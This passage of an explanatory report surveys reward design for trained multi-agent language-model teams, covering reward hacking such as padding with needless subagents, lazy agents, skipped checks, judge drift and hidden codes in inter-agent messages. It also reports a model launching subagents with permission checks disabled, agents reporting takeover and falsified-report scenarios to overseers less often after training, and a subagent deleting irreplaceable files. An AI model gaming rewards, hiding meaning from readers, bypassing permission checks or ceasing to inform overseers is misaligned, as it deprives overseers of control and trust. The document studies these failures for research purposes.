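| Verifier and corrector | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All three | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

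Before training, the verifier and corrector made the results slightly worse. After training, they added 2.2 and 3.6 points to the solver's score. Training also carried over between roles: training only on the verifier's and corrector's text improved the solver by about four points, more than training the solver directly did. The experiment doesn't show that separate rewards work better than a shared final reward, because it included no run with a shared one.

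MarsRL's verifier reward depends only on the verdict, not on the explanation. A bug report that blames the wrong step of an incorrect solution therefore earns full reward, even though it may mislead the corrector.

Zhao and colleagues combine a team reward with a checkable local reward for each role. They score the coder mainly on the share of reference tests its program passes. They score the tester on whether a known correct program passes its tests, but a correct program would also pass tests that check almost nothing. They therefore also define a score based on mutation analysis, which measures how many deliberately broken programs the tests catch.

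Their Sudoku reward shows that a checkable score can track success only loosely. For the reasoning agent, 80% of the local reward depends on the share of the grid it has just filled in and only 10% on whether the numbers obey the rules. If 10 of the 16 cells start empty, filling them all correctly earns 0.7 and filling them with rule-breaking numbers earns 0.6. Most of the difference in reward between these two outcomes comes from the team reward, which adds 1 for a solved puzzle.

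Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, train agents that review each other's work and credit each call with the outcome that call controls.

In all these systems, the developer fixed the roles in advance and could prepare a check for each. When an orchestrator invents its own subtasks, no such checks exist. If it asks a subagent to list chip makers' directors, for example, nobody has prepared a reference list to compare the answer with. Liu, Luo and colleagues prompt the orchestrator in E³-ORCH to set concrete, independently verifiable milestones, but their training does not score whether the frozen executors reached each one.

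### Working back from the final answer

When only the final answer has a reference, a developer can estimate the value of each earlier output from the final answers it leads to. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith et al., 2024) did this for a generator, a verifier and a refiner, all starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each question, the generator produced three answers, the verifier wrote three critiques of each answer, and the refiner wrote three final answers from each critique, 27 in all. A critique's value is the share of its three final answers that are correct, and an initial answer's value is the share of its nine final answers that are correct.

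Outputs with a value above 0.5 count as good. Each role first learns to imitate its good outputs. The verifier and refiner then train on pairs of good and bad outputs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the good output more likely relative to the bad one.

MALT and MarsRL can score the same critique differently. If the first answer is right, the verifier raises a false alarm, and two of the three refinements keep the right answer, MALT gives the critique a value of 0.67 and labels it good, while MarsRL would penalise it. If the verifier finds a real error but the refiner cannot fix it, MALT labels the critique bad and MarsRL rewards it. MALT's roles get different labels, but all the labels come from the final answer, so the horizon still covers the whole task. MALT only averages graded final answers, although Zhang lists it among methods with a trained scorer for each role.

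With a majority vote over three runs, MALT scored 2.5 to 3.75 points higher on three benchmarks than the same three roles without training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 57.25%, compared with 53.5% for the untrained roles. The standard deviations across four test samples ranged from 1.5 to 4 points. Without voting, MALT led by 0.5 points on MATH and scored 1.25 points lower on GSM8K, so the benefit depended heavily on the vote.

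### A model or the orchestrator as judge

A language model can judge almost any report against its instructions. M-GRPO gets its subtask score this way, and FoldGRPO uses a small model to penalise branches that stray from their subtask. But such a judge measures how well the report appears to follow the instructions, and unless it repeats the research, it may miss outdated facts, such as a listed director who resigned last month.

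Judges can also be poor at predicting which output will help the rest of the system. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 20 examples and asked it to score intermediate outputs from five systems, including medical question answering and code generation. It gave the higher score to the output with the higher expected final reward only 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A newer judge might do better. Zhang also describes the risk that a judge from the same model family as the subagent can drift along with it until the score carries no information.

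The orchestrator is better placed to judge relevance because it knows why it delegated the subtask. SERA comes close to having the orchestrator judge relevance, since the parent writes the criteria, but criteria written in advance can omit something that turns out to matter. If the orchestrator instead rates the report after finishing the task, the rating can reflect later events, but it is then no longer purely a subtask reward.

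The orchestrator also needs an incentive to rate accurately. If its ratings affect only the subagent's reward, an inaccurate rating does not lower the orchestrator's score in that rollout. It may make subagents worse later in training, but GRPO compares attempts made with the same weights, so the comparison does not capture this effect.

### A trained scorer for each role

*Optimas* trains a scorer for each component of a system. It runs the system up to that component, samples two outputs, and continues from each several times to estimate its average final reward. The scorer then learns to rank the better output higher by minimising

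loss = −log σ(score of better output − score of worse output)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The scorers share one language model and differ only in a small final layer. They ranked pairs correctly 78.0% of the time on average, ranging from 65% in medical question answering to 91% in code generation.

Once trained, a scorer can evaluate many outputs without running the rest of the system. It becomes less accurate as other components change, because the same output may lead to a different final reward. *Optimas* therefore keeps collecting small batches of new comparisons and accepts a change to a component only if it raises the final reward on a validation set. Across the five systems, *Optimas* achieved an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best competing method. Those gains come from changes to prompts and settings as well as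 to model weights.

This reward comes at the end of a subtask but includes a forecast of what follows, like the corrected door scores in the two-door example. A subagent trained on it could also learn the quirks of the final metric. In one system that scored answers by word overlap with the reference, the scorer came to give short outputs higher scores.

### When a higher subtask score helps the whole task

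The condition that *Optimas* tries to maintain can be written with the earlier notation, where g(m) is the subtask score of report m and Q(m) is the average final score that follows it. For any two reports on the same assignment,

if g(m) > g(m′), then Q(m) ≥ Q(m′)

A change that raises the subagent's reward then never lowers the system's. The two reports on chip makers' directors violate this condition.

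*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses a stricter version. It calls a system "factored" if a change by one agent raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global reward. Individual rewards that add up to the global reward don't guarantee this. In one example, two routers each send a packet. A shared link carries a penalty of 1 for one packet but a total of 8 for two, and each router also has a private link with a penalty of 2. Each router expects a penalty of 1 on the shared link, so both use it and the total is 8. If both had used their private links, the total would have been 4. Similarly, subagents that share a limited number of searches could each improve their own report while making the others' reports worse.

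A shared outcome reward always meets the condition, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that individual rewards cannot, in general, both meet the condition and depend only on each agent's own action. A subtask reward gives a clear signal because it depends mostly on the subagent's own work, but it is not guaranteed to meet the condition.

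Whether the condition holds also depends on how the other instances behave. *ARMS* (2026) proves that, in deterministic settings, replacing each agent's reward leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if the new reward ranks that agent's trajectories in the same order as the original reward while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Those policies change during co-training, so a subtask score that ranks reports correctly at first may later rank them incorrectly.

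At each turn, Zhao and colleagues' method samples four candidate actions and continues from the one with the highest immediate reward. They justify this by assuming, without testing it, that a higher immediate reward never means a lower chance of final success.

Role-specific rewards may also not be enough if the agents are trained separately. On the path-planning task where jointly trained agents succeeded 96% of the time, two agents trained separately and then combined succeeded only 16% of the time. Both set-ups used the same role-specific reward functions, so the difference probably came from joint training.

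### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the task. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a complete rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

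The form is also necessary in general, because any other extra reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, could make a worse policy optimal in some environment. One of Zhao and colleagues' local rewards does not have this form. They define a potential that rises as an agent gets closer to its goal, but give a fixed reward whenever the potential does not fall, so an agent that stands still receives as much from that part of the reward as one that advances.

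Suppose the misleading subtask score from the two-report example serves as a potential that is zero at the start and end of the task:

| Report | When the report arrives | After the report | Final success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorough | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The grader's preference for the terse report does no harm because the system later loses the reward it received. But a subagent trained on a subtask reward keeps the 0.9, because its context and its reward both end with the report.

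Varying team size causes another problem. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee to several players, each with its own potential, and proves that the Nash equilibria stay the same. But the proof assumes a fixed set of players, while an orchestrator decides how many subagents to create. If a developer added every subtask score to the orchestrator's reward, three needless subagents that scored 0.9 each would add 2.7, more than the reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

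The guarantee is also weaker when the orchestrator is learning, because preserving the equilibria does not determine which one the orchestrator and its subagents will reach as they adapt to each other.

### Mixing the two rewards

Most developers who use a subtask score combine it with the final outcome. With weight a on final success, the reward is

reward = a × final success + (1 − a) × subtask score

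The thorough report gains 0.2a from final success and loses 0.1(1 − a) on the subtask score, so it earns more only when a > 1/3. The last column of the next table shows how many rollouts each report needs for the reward gap to reach twice its standard error, assuming the grader always gives the same report the same score.

| Weight on final success | Thorough minus terse | Rollouts with each report |
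|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 46 |
| 1/3 | 0 | no gap to detect |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 184 |
| 0.8 | +0.14 | 60 |
| 1 | +0.20 | 46 |

At a weight of 0.2, the model learns the wrong preference as quickly as it learns the right one under a purely shared reward. M-GRPO's weights of 0.4 and 0.5 correspond to a = 0.44, not far above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues weighted the team and local rewards equally and did not tune the ratio.

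The threshold depends on how much the report affects the outcome. If the subtask grader prefers the worse report by an amount d and the better report raises final success by D, the better report wins only when

a > d ÷ (d + D)

In a team of ten subagents where each report changes final success by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.83, so a weight that works for a small team can reinforce the wrong behavior in a larger one.

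Normalisation can also shift the balance. Liu, Luo and colleagues normalise each of their orchestrator's rewards separately before adding them. If a developer did this with equal numbers of the two reports, the subtask scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with about 0.49 for final success. Dividing by these values would enlarge the difference in subtask scores far more than the difference in final success, and the threshold would again be about 0.83.

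Zhang found that developers had tuned the weights by hand for every mixed reward in the survey, and that none of the methods adjusted them automatically during training.

### When the instruction is wrong

A subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still cause the final answer to be wrong. Suppose the orchestrator asks for "only the names listed on each company's own website", and the subagent finds a recent resignation notice elsewhere. The instruction excludes the notice, so a grader that checks the report against the instruction will give full marks to an outdated list that still includes the person who resigned.

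The damage can also go beyond the answer. If an orchestrator that needs disk space tells a subagent to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year, the subagent may delete the only copy of some tax records. A subtask reward would reinforce that deletion. A shared outcome reward would discourage it only if losing the records affected the final score.

Training the orchestrator on the final outcome can teach it to write better instructions if mistakes in the instructions are common enough and lower the final score. Simple checks on the plan do not replace this training. E³-ORCH rewards plans that are well formed and executable, but a plan to research the wrong industry can meet both criteria.

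Another option is to reward a subagent for objecting to a bad assignment. If an objection earns a fixed score v, a completed subtask earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, then a subagent that would succeed with probability p has a higher expected reward from objecting whenever v > p. With v = 0.5, training favours objecting to every subtask that is more likely to fail than succeed, including difficult but sensible ones. A grader could instead reward only justified objections, but it would need information about the orchestrator's goal to recognise them.

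## How trained delegation exploits its reward

A subagent that objects to every difficult subtask to earn a fixed reward is reward hacking, because it raises the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted to encourage. Orchestrators can also reward hack by changing how much they delegate, and both roles can do so through the messages they send each other. Each failure in the table has a reward that encourages it, but the evidence for these failures varies widely.

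| Failure | Reward that invites it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does everything itself | Final outcome only, while delegation still works badly | Measured |
| One role contributes nothing | Shared outcome reward | Measured |
| Agents stop checking facts for each other | Team score that a shortcut can satisfy | Measured, with optimised prompts |
| The orchestrator creates needless subagents | Bonus for creating subagents | A developer's description |
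| Messages get longer without adding anything | A judge's score for each message | Reports from debate systems |
| Agents make needless tool calls | Reward for successful calls | A survey's description |
| The judge drifts with the model it scores | Score from a related model | Mostly predicted |
| People can no longer follow the messages | Shared outcome reward with both roles training | Older experiments on simpler agents |

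### Doing everything alone

In its report on *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot uses the term "serial collapse" for an orchestrator that falls back on working as a single agent. Working alone may be the best the orchestrator can do at that point in training, so this isn't cheating. But delegation may help only once the orchestrator has learned to do it well.

Suppose that working alone succeeds 60% of the time and good delegation would succeed 70% of the time, but the orchestrator's first attempts at delegation succeed only 45% of the time. A reward based only on the final outcome then discourages delegation. Once the orchestrator delegates in only 1% of rollouts, just 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain any delegation. The model learns nothing from the other groups about whether to delegate.

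*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind in an orchestrator that calls other agents as tools. When reinforcement learning started directly from a base model, the model rarely wrote calls that the software could execute. Most rollouts ended in errors, and the model drifted towards answering without tools. Supervised fine-tuning on valid calls before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. Some of the fine-tuning examples showed recovery from errors, which taught the model to use error messages to repair its calls. In another measured case, the search system that Feng and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its search agent.

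An orchestrator can also delegate too narrowly. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces describes orchestrators that send nearly all their subtasks to one subagent because that one is slightly better than the others. Zhang found no general fix for this problem.

### Lazy agents

Under a shared outcome reward, an agent can take part in every rollout, contribute almost nothing and still receive full credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in *ReMA* (2025), a two-role system for solving mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, much like an orchestrator, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two take turns, share weights and receive the same advantage for the final answer.

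After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank response or repeated what the meta-thinking agent had written. The prompt that *ReMA* used to prepare its multi-turn training examples allows this, because it has the meta-thinking agent confirm the answer before the reasoning agent states it in the required format. If the meta-thinking agent has already solved the problem, the reasoning agent can copy the solution.

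Zhang, Li and their co-authors measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During *ReMA*'s training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

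Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness partly to the way *ReMA* averages its updates:

weight of each turn = advantage ÷ number of turns in the rollout

Suppose two successful rollouts begin the same way and both have an advantage of +1. If one ends after two turns and the other after six, each turn gets a weight of 0.5 in the short rollout and 0.17 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the short rollout three times as strongly. Early in training, rollouts with lazy behaviour did have fewer turns.

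This explanation seems incomplete. If both rollouts fail with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.5 and −0.17, so training also discourages the short rollout three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues state that the shorter failure gets the smaller penalty, but under their formula it gets the larger one. If lazy and active rollouts succeeded equally often, and success did not affect their length, the stronger rewards and penalties for short rollouts would cancel on average. The averaging could still favour laziness if failures tended to run longer than successes, because it would then dilute the penalties more than the rewards.

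Their method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It gives each step credit for its influence, estimated from how much removing the step changes the probability of the next one. Averaging over similar steps in other rollouts makes the estimate more stable without requiring extra runs.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier outputs and start again, since longer exchanges give it more chances to build on its own mistakes. A restart earns +1 if leaving out those outputs makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 if it does the reverse.

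These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks with models of two sizes:

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| *ReMA* | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA's two agents did worse than a single trained agent, while Dr. MAMR's did better. Part of Dr. MAMR's lead is a 10-point gain on AIME 2024 with the larger model, which amounts to only three problems. With the same model, it was slightly behind the single agent on MATH500 and GSM8K.

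In an ablation on four benchmarks with the smaller model, the full method averaged 50.0%. Restoring the division by turns lowered this to 45.0%, removing the influence credit to 43.6%, and removing restarts to 47.2%. The division therefore hurts performance in practice, even though the theoretical argument has a gap. Stability may also explain some of the improvement, because *ReMA*'s training reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps and Dr. MAMR's did not.

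Rewarding an agent for its influence could create a new exploit. A confident mistake can change the next step as much as a useful correction does, so an agent might learn to write text that its partner cannot ignore. The outcome reward discourages this only when the mistake affects the final answer.

### Skipping checks that help a teammate

An agent may also have a reason to do less when helping a teammate costs it some of its own reward. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with pairs of agents. Each agent had a case with a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent could reveal. Checking cost a fee, and the agent also gave up a reward of 0.35 for work of its own. When Malenfant varied one agent's share of the team reward, checking paid off for that agent only if

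share of team reward > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, for example, checking benefited the agent only if it received more than 45% of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. The models were responding to incentives described in their prompts, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning would teach them.

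Malenfant also optimised the agents' instructions with GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts to raise a score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompt exploited the fact that the unsafe option in these cases always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

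A trained orchestrator could take a similar shortcut. If none of its training questions involved a recent resignation, it could stop asking subagents to check for resignations without losing reward. Malenfant's method, CREDIT, addresses this by pairing cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so an agent cannot solve both without the hidden information.

### Creating subagents to collect a bonus

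Moonshot's temporary bonus for creating subagents counters serial collapse but can encourage the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot classes this as reward hacking and discourages it with its bonus for finished subtasks.

The following invented example gives each bonus a weight of 0.2:

| Behaviour | Task score | Creation bonus | Finishing bonus | Total |
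|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Padding with trivial subtasks | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Real decomposition | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 |

Padding gives the worst task score but earns 0.35 more than working alone. An orchestrator that has not yet discovered real decomposition will therefore learn to pad. The finishing bonus doesn't prevent this, because trivial subtasks finish too. The bonus can even make padding the best option, since difficult subtasks are more likely to fail. If fewer than a quarter of the subtasks in the real decomposition finished, its total would fall below padding's 0.95.

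With both bonuses removed, only the task scores remain and padding ranks last again. If the two weights are reduced together, however, padding still scores higher than working alone until the weights total less than 0.05, an eighth of their original sum. Even without bonuses, padding and working alone differ in task success by only five percentage points. It would take about 780 rollouts of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so padding could persist after the bonuses are removed.

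If training removes the bonuses before the orchestrator has learned real decomposition, working alone becomes its best option and serial collapse returns. Zhang's survey found no principled schedule for reducing such bonuses, and suggests basing one on a measurable sign of convergence instead of the number of training steps.

*Avalon-M1* uses a deadline to make parallel work worthwhile, because extra agents help only if the team earns more before time runs out. A higher score doesn't prove that the agents divided the work well, because a single agent allowed to think for longer and use as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain.

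Counting active subagents is also a poor test. Of the ten models Gao and colleagues compared, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. This difference alone is not evidence of reward hacking. Their measure of time saved could also miss padding, because it divides the time the same work would take in sequence by the actual time. Three subagents running the same ten-minute search at once would score 30 ÷ 10 = 3, the same score as three that ran different searches.

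### Exploits in reports and tool calls

When a judge scores each message, agents can learn to write what the judge scores highly. According to Zhang's survey, agents in debate systems made their messages longer to collect partial credit. One method in the survey, Debate-as-Reward, instead rewards messages that resolve the disagreement. A judge can also become biased toward short outputs, as the *Optimas* scorer did.

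The survey also describes orchestrators that copy a subagent's summary into their own text. The copying adds no information, but it looks like progress to a grader that scores intermediate steps.

A shared outcome reward doesn't need a judge, but it can fail to train out false reports. *s³* gives everything a team writes the same advantage, so when the team succeeds, training usually reinforces any false reports it wrote along the way.

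Rewarding each successful tool call can encourage needless calls. Rewarding the success rate instead, as MATPO does, removes most of this incentive. But if a subagent made two calls and one failed, adding eight trivial searches that succeed would still raise its success rate from 50% to 90%. Tool calls contribute at most 0.1 to MATPO's reward, averaged over the two roles, so the extra searches would add only 0.02. However, if every rollout in a group reached the correct answer, such small differences would determine the advantages.

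A judge can drift along with the model it scores. This is a particular risk in SERA, where one network is both worker and judge, so training the worker also changes the judge. If the average subtask score rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while final success stayed at 60%, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhang's survey notes that benchmarks for judges can reveal drift but cannot prevent it. CriticLean, one of the few exceptions in the survey, trains its critic against the proof checker Lean, which does not rely on another model's judgment.

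### Whether people can still read the messages

A shared outcome reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the agents' messages. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training for team performance can therefore make messages harder to read. It cites an older experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who trained agents to communicate in human language and then optimised them for a task score. The messages remained useful to the agents but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning.

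*Xeno-Interpretability* also raises the possibility that a message could stay grammatical while its meaning to the receiving agent depended on internal states a human reader could not recover. For example, a subagent might learn to end a list of directors with "checked" when its sources agreed and "verified" when they did not. An orchestrator trained alongside the subagent could learn to use this difference. If the orchestrator were frozen, the subagent would have to use words the orchestrator already understood. A penalty on tokens would further encourage shorthand.

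There is little direct evidence from language model teams. Agents in *Learning to Communicate* (2026) pass plans to one another as internal numerical data. These plans are unreadable by design, so they don't show that text drifts during training. The critic is prompted to write out the plan it received, but people see only the critic's account of it. Better performance may give developers a reason to accept such a channel. Zhang's survey reports that LatentMAS, another system that replaces text with internal data, gained 14.6% without training.

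Developers could test for a hidden code by replacing each subagent's report with a faithful paraphrase. If the trained orchestrator then gave fewer correct answers, the original wording probably carried information that the paraphrase lost.

### Subagents without permission checks

Anthropic's alignment assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model describes a different misuse of delegation, in which the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Monitoring caught these cases during internal deployment. Together with attempts to work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, they made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

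The cases don't show that the model was gaming a training reward. But an outcome reward could encourage such behaviour if a permission check blocked the way to a correct answer and the grader scored only the answer. A subtask reward could do the same if it didn't depend on how the subagent completed its assignment.

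## What developers have disclosed about training agent swarms

Whether a commercial system is prone to these failures depends partly on which roles its developer trained and what it rewarded them for. Swarm size is a poor guide to either. Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents, but Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. General Reasoning's Avalon-M1 has at most nine agents, and the company trained all of them.

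### How General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, an agent called the CEO receives the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role description and a set of tools. It can fire specialists or hire new ones at any time. The CEO is a typical orchestrator, but the specialists do more than ordinary subagents. They stay for the whole task unless the CEO fires them, talk to one another on a message board, edit shared files and can read the full record of any teammate's work.

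All the agents run on one set of weights. General Reasoning started from Nvidia's open base model for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. It fine-tuned this model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2, and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research.

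The reward for a rollout is the undiscounted total that all its agents earn:

R = sum over agents k and tokens t of r(k, t)

In most environments, training compares 16 rollouts of the same task. Every token that any agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. The update to a specialist's text therefore depends on what the organisation earns after the CEO fires that specialist and on what it earned before the specialist joined. The earlier earnings only add noise, because the specialist's text could not have affected them.

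General Reasoning gave rollouts a deadline, which makes parallel work worthwhile. The deadline rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. A rollout keeps whatever reward it has earned when time runs out, so General Reasoning favoured tasks with partial credit, such as rebuilding a software library, where the reward can be the share of tests passed. Two rollouts that both passed every test would score the same, even if one finished hours earlier.

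General Reasoning's reward also includes terms unrelated to the result. It penalises tool errors, and it penalises a rollout for each specialist that the CEO could have hired but did not. Like Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents, this second penalty directly encourages delegation, so a fully staffed organisation is not evidence that the CEO found every specialist useful.

### What the organisations learned

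Early in training, specialists typically all reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO increasingly hired a lead engineer. In 15 software-building environments, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's. The lead made twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists, so its role was not mainly to manage or summarise. Coordination made up 6.5% of its calls, compared with 31% for the rest.

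The share of plans that divided a program into components for different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The proportion of organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Longer deadlines may explain some of that increase, but the tokens spent on reviews per hour of activity also roughly tripled, from 900 to 2,900. Similar changes appeared on tasks outside the training set.

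General Reasoning compared the time that agents spent coordinating with two simple models. If one communication channel takes a share c of an agent's time, a team of n agents spends

c × (n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone

2c × (n − 1) ÷ n if messages follow a reporting tree

With one specialist, n is 2 and both formulas give c, which General Reasoning measured at 12%. Using that value, the first formula predicts 96% for a CEO with eight specialists, and the second predicts 21%. The measured figure was 30%, much closer to the second formula's prediction for a tree.

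Larger teams wrote more code, but not in proportion to their size. Lines of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended environments and 0.31 in those with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a rough measure of useful work, and leaving the CEO out of the count may lower the exponents.

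The shared reward is a plausible cause of some of these changes, but General Reasoning did not train a comparison model on individual rewards. It acknowledges that it built a hierarchy into the system by starting with a CEO and that human writing in the pre-training data may have influenced the roles.

Training on a collective reward did not make the agents more cooperative in general. General Reasoning tested checkpoints on a stag hunt, a game in which eight agents each choose between a safe payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The share cooperating fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not self-interest. In a public goods game where agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

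The agents also became less likely to report problems to people. In three scenarios, they could take control from a human committee, join a cyberattack or sign a falsified safety report. They almost always refused, but what else they did changed:

- In the takeover scenario, every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, at most 7% of runs did.
- In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero.
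- In the safety-report scenario, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68% to a low of 36%, returned to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%.

General Reasoning suggests that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. Its experiments do not test this explanation or show whether individual rewards would have had the same effect.

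### Comparisons at equal token budgets

On 16 benchmarks, an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average than a single agent running on the same weights. It also used far more tokens, so General Reasoning added two comparisons. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the same model then chose one of their answers. These are some of the results, with averages calculated from the published scores:

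| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation | Single agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (software) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
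| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Most of the gain therefore came from using more tokens. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. The single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long (for example, 132 minutes per mathematical proof instead of 48), and the eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. General Reasoning calculated these times assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens per second. A developer without enough hardware to run nine agents at full speed would see a smaller benefit.

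Larger organisations did not always do better. On the mathematical proofs, a limit of four specialists gave 45.2%, while a limit of eight gave 39.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, a limit of two gave 35.3% and a limit of eight gave 23.5%. The penalty for unfilled places may have contributed by training the CEO to hire more specialists than the task needed.

Jha and colleagues object that *Avalon-M1* does not show that coordination beats best-of-N sampling (running several independent attempts and keeping the best) from a model trained alone on a matched budget. Every column in the table uses the same weights, and about 90% of the training tokens came from team rollouts. A model that spent the whole training budget working alone might have been a stronger single agent. General Reasoning acknowledges that it lacked the compute to train one.

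The eight separate agents are also a weaker comparison than true best-of-N, because the model that chose among their answers could overlook a correct one. The organisation led them by only 0.8 points on average, so better selection might have erased that lead. The results support using an organisation to get answers from this model faster, but they don't show that training a team produces a better system than training a single agent with the same compute.

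Some evidence suggests that the training taught the model to use its teammates. When General Reasoning put Nvidia's own trained version of Nemotron 3 Super into the same organisation, that version scored 2.7 points lower on average than when it worked alone. But it had never trained with these tools, so unfamiliarity with them could explain the drop.

### Kimi models after K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* still contains Moonshot's clearest statement about its training method. Kimi's product guide, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, also describes the subagents as "frozen", but it describes Agent Swarm as a product and does not specify a model.

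Later announcements mostly concern how many subagents the models can run. Moonshot raised the limit to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in K2.6. For K3, Kimi describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events that used more than 20 subagents at once and produced seven visualisations, two tables and a literature review.

Neither figure shows that Moonshot has started to train subagents. An orchestrator could learn to manage 300 frozen subagents just as it learned to manage 100, and a developer can raise the limit without new training. Moonshot may have kept or changed the K2.5 method for K2.6, K3 and the later K3.1 Pro.

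### MiniMax's training system

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes Forge, the reinforcement learning software that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, uses. In Forge, the boundary between the policy and its environment is the point where the model generates text. Any agent software can send requests to the model through a gateway, and a shared store collects the resulting rollouts for training.

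PARL treats everything a subagent does as part of the orchestrator's environment. Under Forge's definition, by contrast, a subagent that runs on the model in training is part of the policy whenever it generates text, so Forge could train both roles. MiniMax would still have to choose which instances' text to include in the update and what reward to assign to it, because the architecture doesn't specify either.

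According to MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), the first version of Forge could train black-box agents, whose internal workings are hidden from the training system. The second version supports models with 3 trillion parameters, contexts of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 processors. MiniMax used it to train M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters.

MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute on reinforcement learning. It used CISPO, an update rule that General Reasoning also used for most of Avalon-M1's environments. CISPO caps the extra weight a token can get when the model has become more likely to write it since the rollout. MiniMax also trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. Avalon-M1's specialists, by contrast, are instances of one model working on the same task. None of these details shows how MiniMax rewards delegation.

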